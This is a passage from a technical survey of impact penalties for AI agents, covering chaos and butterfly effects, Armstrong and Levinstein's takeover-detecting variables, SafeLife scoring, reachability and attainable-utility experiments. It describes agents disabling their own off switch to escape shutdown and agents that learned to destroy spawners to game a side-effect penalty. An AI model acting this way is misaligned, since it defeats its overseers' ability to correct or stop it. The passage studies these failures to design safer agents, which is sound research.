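We therefore learn less and less about B from knowing that A happened. In the example that gave the butterfly effect its name, A is the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil and B is a tornado in Texas. If the butterfly had not flapped, but everything else had been the same, the weather a few weeks later would have been quite different. Tornadoes are rare, so that particular tornado would almost certainly not have happened, and in this sense it depends on the flap. But the proportion of slightly different ways of flapping that lead to a tornado is about the same as the proportion of ways of sitting still that do.

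Park illustrates this with the baker's map, which imitates the kneading of dough. Each round stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The starting points that end up in the top half after n rounds form vertical stripes, each 1/2ⁿ of the width of the square. After two rounds the stripes are a quarter of the square wide, so a rough idea of where a point started is usually enough to tell which half it will end up in. After eleven rounds they are 1/2,048 of the square wide, so the prediction requires knowing the starting point much more precisely.

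Suppose an agent moves the point to the right by exactly 1/2,048 of the square's width before the eleven rounds begin. The agent can be certain that this will change the answer, from top to bottom or from bottom to top. But if it knows the starting position only to within a range of 1% of the width, that range covers about twenty stripes, half of which lead to the top. The probability that the point ends at the top is then within about one percentage point of 50%, whether or not the agent moves it. The outcome distance, which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, is therefore at its maximum, while the distribution distance is almost zero.

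In a later version of the paper, Park compares a change in the distant past to rolling the dice again. Park also corrects the philosopher Barry Loewer, who took the butterfly effect to mean that a flap can alter the probability of a storm. Lorenz had said that if a flap can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

An action can thus leave an event's probability unchanged either because it has no effect on the event or because its effect is too unpredictable. Park borrows an example of the first from James Woodward, in which Suzy breaks a bottle in Boston with a rock just as someone sneezes in Chicago. The bottle would have broken without the sneeze. The tornado does depend on the flap, but too sensitively for anyone to find a correlation. A distribution distance gives both the sneeze and the flap almost no penalty. One could object that this overlooks a real difference,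 since the flap did alter what happened to the people in the tornado's path.

Park argues that our ordinary concept of a cause combines two ideas, that the effect would have been different without the cause and that the cause makes the effect more or less probable. He argues that when these conflict, there is no fact about which is right, so he leaves open whether the flap caused the tornado. A designer of impact penalties can leave it open too, because as far as the agent can tell, the flap is as likely to spare a town as to destroy it, which gives the agent no reason to prefer keeping still.

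The argument depends on not knowing the exact starting state. Park notes that if the state is known exactly, determinism makes the probability of every later event either 0 or 1. The distribution distance then becomes as large as the outcome distance. Ordinary outside disturbances make the exact state harder to know. A comment in the forum discussion *Does butterfly affect?* suggests adding a little random noise to a chaotic system at every moment and asking how far one extra nudge shifts the whole range of possible worlds. The nudge's effect is typically lost in the noise.

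Mixing does not apply to everything an agent might affect. If it did, the distribution distance would fall to zero for every action in the long run, including murder. Predictably, a broken vase stays broken and an extinct species stays extinct, so these changes have a lasting effect on the probabilities.

### Twenty billion questions

Comparing probabilities is not enough if the agent describes the future in too much detail. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which someone turned the AI on, X, with the world in which nobody did, ¬X. A complete description of any world includes whether the AI is running, so every such world has probability zero under at least one of X and ¬X. The total variation distance is therefore 1 whatever the AI does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite because one distribution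 gives zero probability to worlds that are possible under the other.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to describe each world only by a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for these variables count as the same world. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on the list, because it reveals at once whether the AI is on, but the whole county's consumption can if the AI's share is small enough to be lost in the normal variation. They thought a superintelligent AI might require millions or billions of variables, chosen to be as diverse as possible so that it could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The variables, which don't have to capture what people care about, are meant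 to reveal the early stages of a takeover, since an AI that already controlled the world could set them however it liked.

With V standing for a complete set of answers, they define the penalty as

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible sets of answers. This is a distribution distance, so it ignores chaos, but it also ignores almost everything else. Suppose there are only 100 variables, each of which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI makes sure that one variable is 1, half of these probabilities double and the rest fall to zero. None changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so R is about 10⁻³⁰. The total variation distance is 1/2, because the variable was going to be 1 half the time and is now going to be 1 always.

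Larger interventions hardly raise R. If the AI fixes 80 of the variables and leaves 20 dependent on the weather, R is about one in a million. It stays below 0.01 until the AI has fixed 94 of them. Adding variables weakens the penalty instead of making it stricter, as it should, because it divides the probability among more sets of answers. With billions of variables, an AI could end civilization and still have an R close to zero if a few dozen weather variables remained random.

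Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already suggested adding up the differences over all worlds, and half of that sum is the total variation distance. This fixes the problem with the 100 variables but creates another. Suppose the AI foresees that it will shift each of 100,000 independent variables from a 50% chance of being 1 to a 51% chance. Each shift is slight, but together they make it easy to tell whether the AI is on, so the total variation distance is above 0.99, almost the same as if the AI had fixed every variable. The penalty is saturated again, this time by small effects the AI can predict.

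A simple alternative is to average the changes in each variable's probability. Fixing one of 100 variables then gives 0.005, fixing 80 of them gives 0.4, and shifting every variable by one percentage point gives 0.01. However, this average misses changes in the correlations between variables. If two dams each have a 1% chance of failing, the average is the same whether they would fail independently or always on the same day.

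Naiff and Goel also turned the list of questions into a formula. They collect the answers for a state s in a list of numbers Φ(s), and as an example of a suitable penalty they give

R = E[‖Φ(s) − Φ(baseline)‖∞]

The symbols ‖ ‖∞ mean the largest difference between any answer and the corresponding answer under the baseline. The same paper argues for counting only predictable impact, but this formula is an outcome distance because it compares the two futures before it averages. If x in the logistic map is the only variable, R settles at 0.405 for both pushes. If the agent draws the baseline future independently, R is 0.405 even for doing nothing, because two random values of x differ by that much on average. The problem is worse with billions of variables, because only the largest difference counts and some variable that depends on the weather will always differ greatly.

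Naiff and Goel leave other choices open, and a small change to the formula would remove the butterfly effects from the penalty. If the agent averages each answer before subtracting, it gets nearly the same average for every chaotic variable with and without its action. But a plan that turns every summer into either a drought or a flood may also leave the average rainfall unchanged, so the agent needs to compare more of the distribution than its mean.

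### Importance and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein's next proposal asks how much it matters whether the AI is on. It uses a large collection of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome to say how good it is. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where u′ is any of these utility functions and S is any selection from a large stock of facts about the world. If the AI has little impact, then learning that it is on should hardly change how well anyone expects things to go, by any of these standards and whatever else they know. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a collection that probably includes everything people do or might care about. They exclude functions that directly value the AI's being on or off.

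Each average is taken before the subtraction, so unpredictable effects cancel. If the collection contained every function with values between 0 and 1, and there were no extra facts, R would be the total variation distance. A smaller collection based on human concerns would give less weight to the rotation of Io and more to the death of a child. However, the facts in S can make the penalty include chaotic effects again. R is a maximum over all selections of facts, so if the stock included sufficiently exact measurements of the atmosphere, some selection would make the AI's effect on next month's weather predictable. Designers would have to limit the stock to facts that the agent could know and use.

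Another of their proposals equates low impact with being undetectable. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and nothing in today's world gives any evidence of whether they existed, their impact was very probably low. To apply this to an AI, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power who examines the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The AI has to estimate

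R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

Here g is the state of the world at that time, b is what was known beforehand, P is the ideal reasoner's probability, and E′ is the AI's average over what it thinks P might be. The average is outside the absolute value, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. Suppose the AI changes the starting number of a program that produces a long series of apparently random zeros and ones. The AI can't work out the results, so it gives each digit a 50% chance of being one, with or without the change. But it knows that the ideal reasoner could work them out, and that about half the digits will differ. R is therefore about 1/2 for each digit, as it would be with an outcome distance.

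Whether this measure ignores the AI's effects on the weather depends on how precise b is. If b contains only rough measurements, the ideal reasoner can't detect those effects, even with unlimited computing power. If b were exact, every butterfly effect would count. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a reasoner with access to everything might always detect the AI. They therefore suggest revealing the later world to it bit by bit, in random order, and defining R as the smallest share of the data at which it is likely to find one hypothesis ten times better supported than the other. An AI that has transformed the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny share is enough, and R is small when the impact is large. Subtracting μR from the objective would therefore reward the AI for being easier to detect, and designers would have to subtract something like μ(1 − R) instead.

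A penalty that counts only effects detectable at one later date also misses earlier effects that have left no trace by then. An AI could make a person miserable for a year and leave no evidence of it fifty years later.

Finally, Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing only the general shapes of the two sets of probabilities, such as their variances or the number of their peaks. Without a powerful AI, the probability should be spread over many possible futures, whereas an AI that pursues its goal without restraint would concentrate it on a few. This method doesn't require choosing any variables, but they recognize that an AI might optimize the world for its goal while keeping the shape the same. For example, if one of two rivers has a 90% chance of flooding and the AI diverts the danger to the other, the shape doesn't change.

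### Scoring side effects in SafeLife

In practice, an agent usually has to estimate these probabilities by simulating many futures, and comparing the simulated futures directly doesn't work when there are many variables. Suppose the agent simulates 1,000 futures with its action and 1,000 without it, and each future consists of 100 random binary variables. Almost certainly, no two futures will match. The estimated total variation distance is then 1 even when the agent does nothing, so sampling alone pushes the penalty to its maximum.

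In 2021, Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline, averaging over every disturbance that the agent doesn't cause. They knew of no impact penalty that did this. But *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) had already described a benchmark for testing agents that scored side effects in much this way. The benchmark is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbors. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others grow chaotically.

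In SafeLife, an agent moves around a grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells, and then for leaving through an exit. The board also contains green patterns, which a careless agent easily destroys. A safe agent should do its job without destroying them, even though they don't affect its reward. Some levels have *spawners*, which create living cells at random and are surrounded by constantly changing yellow patterns as a result.

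To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run without the agent for 1,000 steps after it finishes at step t, and record every state. They also run a copy of the original board for t steps with no agent, then record its next 1,000 states. For each cell type and grid position, they find the fraction of the 1,000 states in which that type of cell is there. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two resulting maps. Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20 to the score, and moving it by five squares adds 0.76. For longer moves, the amount approaches 1, which is also the amount for adding or removing a cell. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which uses the same score, explains that the extra steps let the board settle after the agent leaves.

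This solves the sampling problem by considering one location at a time, much like the average over separate variables, but some noise remains. Because the spawners are random, two runs differ slightly even if the agent never touches the yellow patterns. With 1,000 states, this adds about 0.1 to the yellow score, which Wainwright and Eckersley report as a fraction of the largest possible effect. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100,000 states.

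The navigation levels present almost the same choice as the data center. The agent has to reach the exit through either oscillating green patterns or random yellow ones. According to the game's documentation, PyPI's *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, walking through either kind permanently changes how it develops. A green pattern usually collapses or grows out of control, while a yellow one becomes a slightly different random pattern with much the same density of living cells. An outcome distance that compared the boards cell by cell would count both as large changes, but the SafeLife score counts mainly the damage to the green pattern.

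Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with no impact penalty and others with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where the agents had to remove red cells near spawners, those without a penalty had an average green score of 0.28 and a yellow score of 0.09, no more than the noise. With a moderate penalty, the green score improved only to 0.23 and the yellow score rose to 0.91. These agents had learned to destroy the spawners because every new yellow cell counted against them. On the navigation levels, agents without a penalty reached the exit 64% of the time, but even a slight penalty reduced this to 7% without making them any safer.

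The starting state is a particularly bad baseline for a board that changes by itself, so these results don't show how an outcome distance with an inaction baseline would have performed. Still, the score can distinguish an agent that leaves a random process running from one that shuts it down, even though both agents' final boards differ from the baseline in many cells.

Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing. An agent trained on it could learn to satisfy that test without learning to avoid side effects in general. Computing the score also requires a perfect simulation of the board with and without the agent. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later trained agents in SafeLife with an attainable-utility penalty instead.

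The score also relies on using 1,000 moments from a single run of the game in place of 1,000 possible futures. Wainwright and Eckersley justify this by pointing out that patterns on the small board either settle down or keep regrowing within far fewer than 1,000 steps, so one long run covers the full range of what could happen. In many real processes, a single run doesn't cover that range. A country that could go to war or stay at peace does only one, and watching it for longer will not reveal how probable the other was. For an action that could change which outcome occurs, the agent has to get the probabilities from its world model.

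## What do reachability penalties make of unpredictable effects?

While SafeLife's score compares what is on the board with what would have been there anyway, reachability penalties compare what the agent could still bring about. A robot that moves a chair can move it back, but it cannot repair a broken vase, so breaking the vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. Designers can penalize this loss without listing vases, sockets and walls.

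The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, E averages over chance events, and max means that the agent follows whichever policy makes this average largest. If y is three steps away and γ is 0.9, R is 0.729. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't lower R, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

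Two penalties use this quantity. Let s be the current state and s′ the baseline state. *Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it would be to get to the baseline from here. *Relative reachability* is the average, over every possible state y, of

max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

This is how much harder y has become to reach. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

### A room with two vases

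Suppose a robot can stand on either of two squares, each with a vase beside it. In one step it can change squares, knock over the vase next to it or do nothing. There are eight states, because the robot has two positions and each vase is either whole or broken. The robot starts on the first square with both vases whole. This starting state is also the baseline, because nothing changes while the robot does nothing.

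| What the robot has done | Unreachability, γ = 1 | Unreachability, γ = 0.9 | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the other square | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Broken the first vase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Broken both vases | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Breaking the first vase raises the unreachability penalty to its maximum, so breaking the second adds no further penalty. Relative reachability penalizes breaking both vases more than breaking one. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, and breaking both makes six unreachable. But in a room with many vases, each breakage adds half as much penalty as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001.

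### The 2018 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared these measures, and a related one based on attainable utility, in small grid worlds. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that worked best, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They measured the agent's behavior with a score hidden from the agent, where 1 meant the behavior the designers wanted and 0 meant the behavior they were trying to prevent.

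In one world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route involved pushing the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently. A slightly longer route involved pushing it to the right, and the agent could push it back from there. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because after pushing the box back the agent is standing on the wrong side of it. Unreachability was therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent scored 0 with every baseline, as it did with no penalty. Relative reachability gave a near-perfect score, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

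In the sushi restaurant, with the starting state as baseline, relative reachability scored 0. Unreachability was the one measure that didn't lead the agent to take the customer's dish, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, whatever it did. The penalty therefore stayed at 1, and the agent behaved as if it had none. This did little harm here, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In a room full of vases, a penalty stuck at its maximum would not have deterred the agent from breaking them.

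Relative reachability worked in all three main test worlds with the stepwise inaction baseline, and also with the ordinary inaction baseline if γ was 1. In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch. Relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline did not prevent this, since disabling the switch only increases what the agent can reach. Penalizing gains in reachability as well as losses did prevent it, but would also discourage the agent from making improvements. Krakovna and colleagues could not test the stepwise version in that world because their code assumed that an action always has the same result in the same state.

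### The weather outside the room

In the restaurant, the moving belt alone made the starting state unreachable. The atmosphere does the same on a far larger scale. Finding two moments when the weather over the whole Northern Hemisphere matched to within measurement error would take about 10³⁰ years of records. If a state's description includes the weather in that much detail, an agent that has disturbed the air has no realistic prospect of reaching the baseline state.

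A second invented room shows what this does to the two penalties. It contains one vase, and the weather outside is one of W equally likely types, with a new type drawn at random at every step. The robot can disturb the weather but can't steer it, so to reach a particular type it has to wait, for W steps on average. The reachability of that type is

r = γ / (γ + W(1 − γ))

Suppose the robot either crosses the room safely or breaks the vase, and in both cases the current weather differs from the baseline weather as a result. With γ = 0.99, the penalties are:

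| Types of weather | Unreachability, crossing safely | Unreachability, breaking the vase | Relative reachability, crossing safely | Relative reachability, breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.0046 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

As the weather is described in finer detail, unreachability approaches its maximum. If the agent draws the baseline weather separately, even standing still incurs nearly the same penalty as crossing the room. A footnote to the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* warns that when there are chance events, a penalty partly measures how random the environment is.

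Relative reachability fails differently. The penalty for breaking the vase is always 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty for crossing safely, which is 100 times here, so the ranking stays correct. But both penalties shrink towards zero, because states with an intact vase and one exact kind of weather were almost unreachable to begin with. Designers could compensate with a huge weight μ if the agent knew every reachability exactly. An agent that has to learn them from experience will make errors much larger than 0.00005, and μ would magnify those errors too.

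The ranking holds because R averages over random outcomes before the penalty subtracts anything, as a distribution distance does. This only helps if the agent's world model represents the weather as random. If the model instead predicts one definite sequence of weather, the agent might trust it as it might trust a forecast from GraphCast. Crossing the room then moves the world onto a different sequence, and the agent can no longer reach any of the states along the old one. With a million types of weather, crossing safely and breaking the vase both incur a penalty of about 0.0001, so the agent has no reason to spare the vase.

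### Coarser states and longer waits

Both penalties work fairly well when there are only ten types of weather. Designers can therefore describe the world coarsely, but then the agent isn't penalized for changing anything the description leaves out. For example, if a state includes only the number of people in a village, replacing all of them with newcomers counts as having no impact.

In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to y. An agent at a distance δ from y earns e^(−δ), which is 0.90 for a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 for a distance of 5. A distance measure that gave little weight to the weather would remove most of the difficulty. They also proposed weighting some states more heavily than others, perhaps using human feedback. Both ideas require someone to decide which differences matter.

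The other option is to raise γ, which discounts delays less. A type of weather has a reachability above one half if W is less than about 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, the reachability of each of the thousand types rises from 0.09 to 0.91. With γ = 1, the weather no longer affects the penalty, and relative reachability is 0 for crossing the room and 0.5 for breaking the vase, however many types there are.

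Raising the discount factor γ toward 1 also shrinks the penalty for damage that takes a long time to repair. If a forest needs 1,000 steps to grow back after an agent fells it, the unreachability of the original forest is almost 1 with γ = 0.99, but only 0.095 with γ = 0.9999 and 0 with γ = 1. An undiscounted penalty applies to extinction and death but not to any damage the agent could eventually repair, even if it never does.

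### How far ahead should the agent look?

Reachability penalties account for some delayed effects on their own. Once a vase is falling and the agent can't catch it, states with the vase intact are already out of reach. But if the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, it could still take the vase off, so those states are still reachable.

Here the stepwise baseline relies on *inaction rollouts*, the two forward projections in which the agent does nothing further. A simple version compares them at a single later moment and misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step k, with weight (1 − γ)γ^k. Permanent damage that begins after n steps has a total weight of γ^n. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.90 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500. So even without a fixed cutoff, damage that comes late enough adds very little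 to the penalty.

Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window as one of the problems with this baseline. In a chaotic world, the window can also be too long. Suppose the two futures stay close until the prediction horizon, at step H, and are unrelated afterwards. Unreachability is then at least γ^H for any action that disturbs the weather. That bound is 0.82 if H is 20 and 0.37 if H is 100. Relative reachability avoids this if the agent averages over many simulated futures, but with only a few, the random differences between them look like impact.

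No single rollout length suits every effect. A rollout that stops at two weeks, when the weather becomes unpredictable, misses a chemical that will reach the groundwater in ten years. The agent has to keep simulating the chemical after that, but represent the weather only by its statistics.

Even with a perfect rollout, the agent may have no incentive to prevent a delayed effect, as with the car and the pedestrian. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, but the agent already incurred the penalty when it opened the door, so it gains nothing by closing it.

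They recommended going back to a baseline of inaction from the start, in which the door never opened. They didn't discuss a disadvantage this has in a chaotic world. The stepwise baseline restarts from what the agent observes now, but a baseline from the start gets older with every step. After a few weeks, the agent knows only the statistics of the weather that inaction would have produced. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan of limited length with doing nothing for the same period. The agent then gets credit for closing the door, and the baseline is never older than the plan.

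### Future tasks

The 2020 paper also replaced the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do other things later. The agent imagines that, after its current task, someone will ask it to reach a randomly chosen goal state. A second, imaginary agent starts from the baseline state and heads for the same goal. The bonus for each goal is

E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. The real agent earns nothing extra by arriving first, so it has no reason to preserve options that would have disappeared anyway. If nothing happens by chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that the agent then can't increase its bonus by departing from the baseline.

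The tests of the future-task bonus used grid worlds without chance events. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect two coins with two boxes in the way. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start pushed both boxes into positions they could never leave. Collecting a coin had already made the start unreachable, so trapping the boxes didn't reduce its reward any further. With the future-task bonus, the agent left both boxes movable. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused an average of 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

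The proof fails when there are chance events. Suppose a goal is 1 step away if a door is unlocked and 11 steps away if it is locked, with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. If the agent does nothing, it and the imaginary agent find the door locked or unlocked independently. Both find it unlocked only a quarter of the time, so the expected bonus is 0.46. If the agent unlocks the door in advance, only the imaginary agent can be delayed, and the expected bonus rises to 0.61, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with the door. Relative reachability doesn't create this incentive, because it averages each agent's prospects separately before comparing them.

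Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who will walk into the room and knock over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to leave the vase alone in the other 90%. They propose comparing the agent's world with a baseline in which every chance event turns out the same way, as in two runs of a simulation with the same random seed. Both agents in the door example would then find the door locked or both would find it unlocked, so unlocking it in advance would gain nothing. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

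Their proposal conflicts with a restriction to predictable consequences. The outcome distance compares the same world with and without the action, so the butterfly effects come back. But their example shows a gap in the restriction. Suppose an agent plans to keep the person out and then to break the vase itself one time in ten. The vase's chance of breaking is 10% with or without the plan, so the plan has no predictable impact on the vase.

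### Learning what can be undone

All these measures require the agent to know how to get from one state to another. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) introduced an easier way to estimate whether an action is reversible, which is to train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's experience came first. A whole vase always comes before the same vase broken, so the network predicts the order with high confidence, and the agent treats the change as irreversible. If two observations come in either order equally often, the agent treats the change between them as reversible.

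This method handles weather well. Two patterns of cloud are about equally likely to come in either order, so the network can't tell which came first and the agent ignores the difference. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that if the agent, behaving as it does now, would return to its earlier state with probability φ, then the reversibility score is at least φ/2. A very low score therefore means that the agent is unlikely to undo the action. A high score doesn't guarantee a return, so cloud patterns that will never recur exactly can still score highly. Steady trends cause the opposite error. If the observations include a calendar, every day looks irreversible. Taking both observations from a short window of time reduces this problem.

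In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal by a stone path or across grass, which its steps would spoil. They trained the network on random wandering, then blocked every action with a score below 0.2. The agent learned the task without spoiling any grass, but more slowly. They warned that a lower threshold could let irreversible actions through and a higher one could prevent the agent from learning the task. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where undoing a single push can take 17 moves, a penalty based on the same score helped an agent consistently solve all 1,000 levels.

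Later researchers used learned reversibility mainly to keep agents from getting stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a similar classifier to recognize irreversible states. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) objected that the 2021 network depends too much on the agent's own habits, since an agent that never happens to go back will mistake reversible moves for irreversible ones. They instead counted how often the agent returned to exactly the same state within a set number of steps. They also moved the agent back a step whenever an action turned out much worse than expected. In a simple cliff-walking game, the two methods together reduced falls by more than 99.8%, mostly because of the moves back. Outside a small game, exact states don't recur, so the count would be zero for every action.

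Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, ask whether a robot can return to any of the states from which its task normally starts, rather than requiring an exact match. Their benchmark checks this by saving the simulator's state, searching for a way back and then restoring the saved state, which is impossible with a real robot. They also trained a network to estimate the probability of return. When a simulated arm was pushing a cube near the edge of a table, the network distinguished falls from safe outcomes almost perfectly. But in the hardest setting they reported for this task, the cube fell in 95% of runs with or without the network, because it was already sliding and the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. They suggest that in such cases the network can only warn of the fall.

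Language-model agents that send emails and delete files need a different approach, because nobody can search all the states of an office to check whether an earlier one can be restored. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, cite both relative reachability and the 2021 network as forerunners, but they have the designer of each tool declare whether its effects can be undone. They class sending an email as irreversible because people will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any such action. This classification doesn't depend on the weather or on what the recipient does after reading the email. Small models trained on these rules followed them with familiar tools. But a model that never saw the declarations learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool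 names, and it often failed to ask when the tools were new.

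## What do attainable-utility penalties make of unpredictable effects?

Relative reachability compares every possible state of the world, including states that nobody would want to reach. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve them. Alexander Turner proposed the method in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) simplified and tested it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

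The designers don't need the agent to pursue any of the auxiliary goals. They hope that if it stays able to do many things, it will also stay able to do what they really wanted, even if they described that badly. For example, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at making almost any product, including whichever one its owners ask for next.

### The formula

For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect for that goal if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal as well as it can. The penalty is

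R = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, do nothing)

The sums run over the auxiliary goals. The denominator is a scaling term that keeps R the same if the designers multiply all the auxiliary rewards by ten. As before, the agent's score for an action is its ordinary reward minus μR. The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

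Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone, as in relative reachability, wouldn't discourage an agent from escaping shutdown.

In the data center from the earlier example, suppose the AI has three auxiliary goals, with these attainable utilities:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Cool the building normally | Start an ice age |
|---|---|---|---|
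| Growing wheat | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Delivering parcels | 8 | 7.9 | 3 |
| Running calculations | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Penalty R | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Normal cooling changes the three values by a total of 0.2, and the scale is 20, so R is 0.01. The ice age changes them by a total of 12, so R is 0.6. If the AI again earns 0 for doing nothing, 9 for normal cooling and 10 for the ice age, it cools the building normally for any μ between about 1.7 and 900.

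### Why unforeseen effects cost nothing

Normal cooling also changes next year's weather, but this doesn't appear in the table because each Q is an average over everything the agent is unsure of. An action can change Q only by earning an immediate reward or by changing the probabilities of what comes next.

Suppose the AI could grow 12 units of wheat in a wet year and 8 in a dry one, and that the two are equally likely whether or not it cools the building. The attainable utility is 10 with or without the cooling, so the penalty is zero, even though the cooling may turn a wet year into a dry one. If the AI instead compared each possible year with the one that would have happened without the cooling, they would differ by 4 units half the time, or by 2 on average. That would add 0.1 to R, ten times the whole penalty for normal cooling.

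AUP is therefore similar to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on how much difference turning an AI on makes, which also averages before subtracting. Their penalty compares how well things will probably go by some standard, while AUP compares how well they would go if the agent tried to meet that standard.

An average can hide effects the agent foresees. A plan that would produce either 20 units of wheat or none, with equal probability, leaves the expected value of the wheat goal at 10. Adding a goal that rewards only harvests above 15 units would reveal the difference, since its chance of success rises from zero to one half. So AUP needs auxiliary goals varied enough to respond to changes in risk.

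*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can't observe the whole state. Its version, belief-AUP, averages each auxiliary utility over the agent's beliefs about the hidden state and penalizes changes in those averages. An effect that doesn't change the beliefs incurs no penalty. The agent gives this penalty priority over its task, so the designers don't have to choose a value of μ to weigh the two against each other.

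### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect that wasn't part of the task's reward. The side effects were permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, the agent disabling its own off switch, saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

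The experiments used 30 randomly chosen auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. One version of AUP also learned its behavior by trial and error, while the others planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
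|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
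| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The comparison is weaker evidence against relative reachability than it looks, because the agent tested used a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices on both points.

When an agent compares only one step, it gets only a small penalty for disabling its off switch. Unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, the episode ends. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1. With inaction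 rollouts, the agent compares its prospects after several steps of doing nothing. By then it would have been shut down if it had left the switch alone, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

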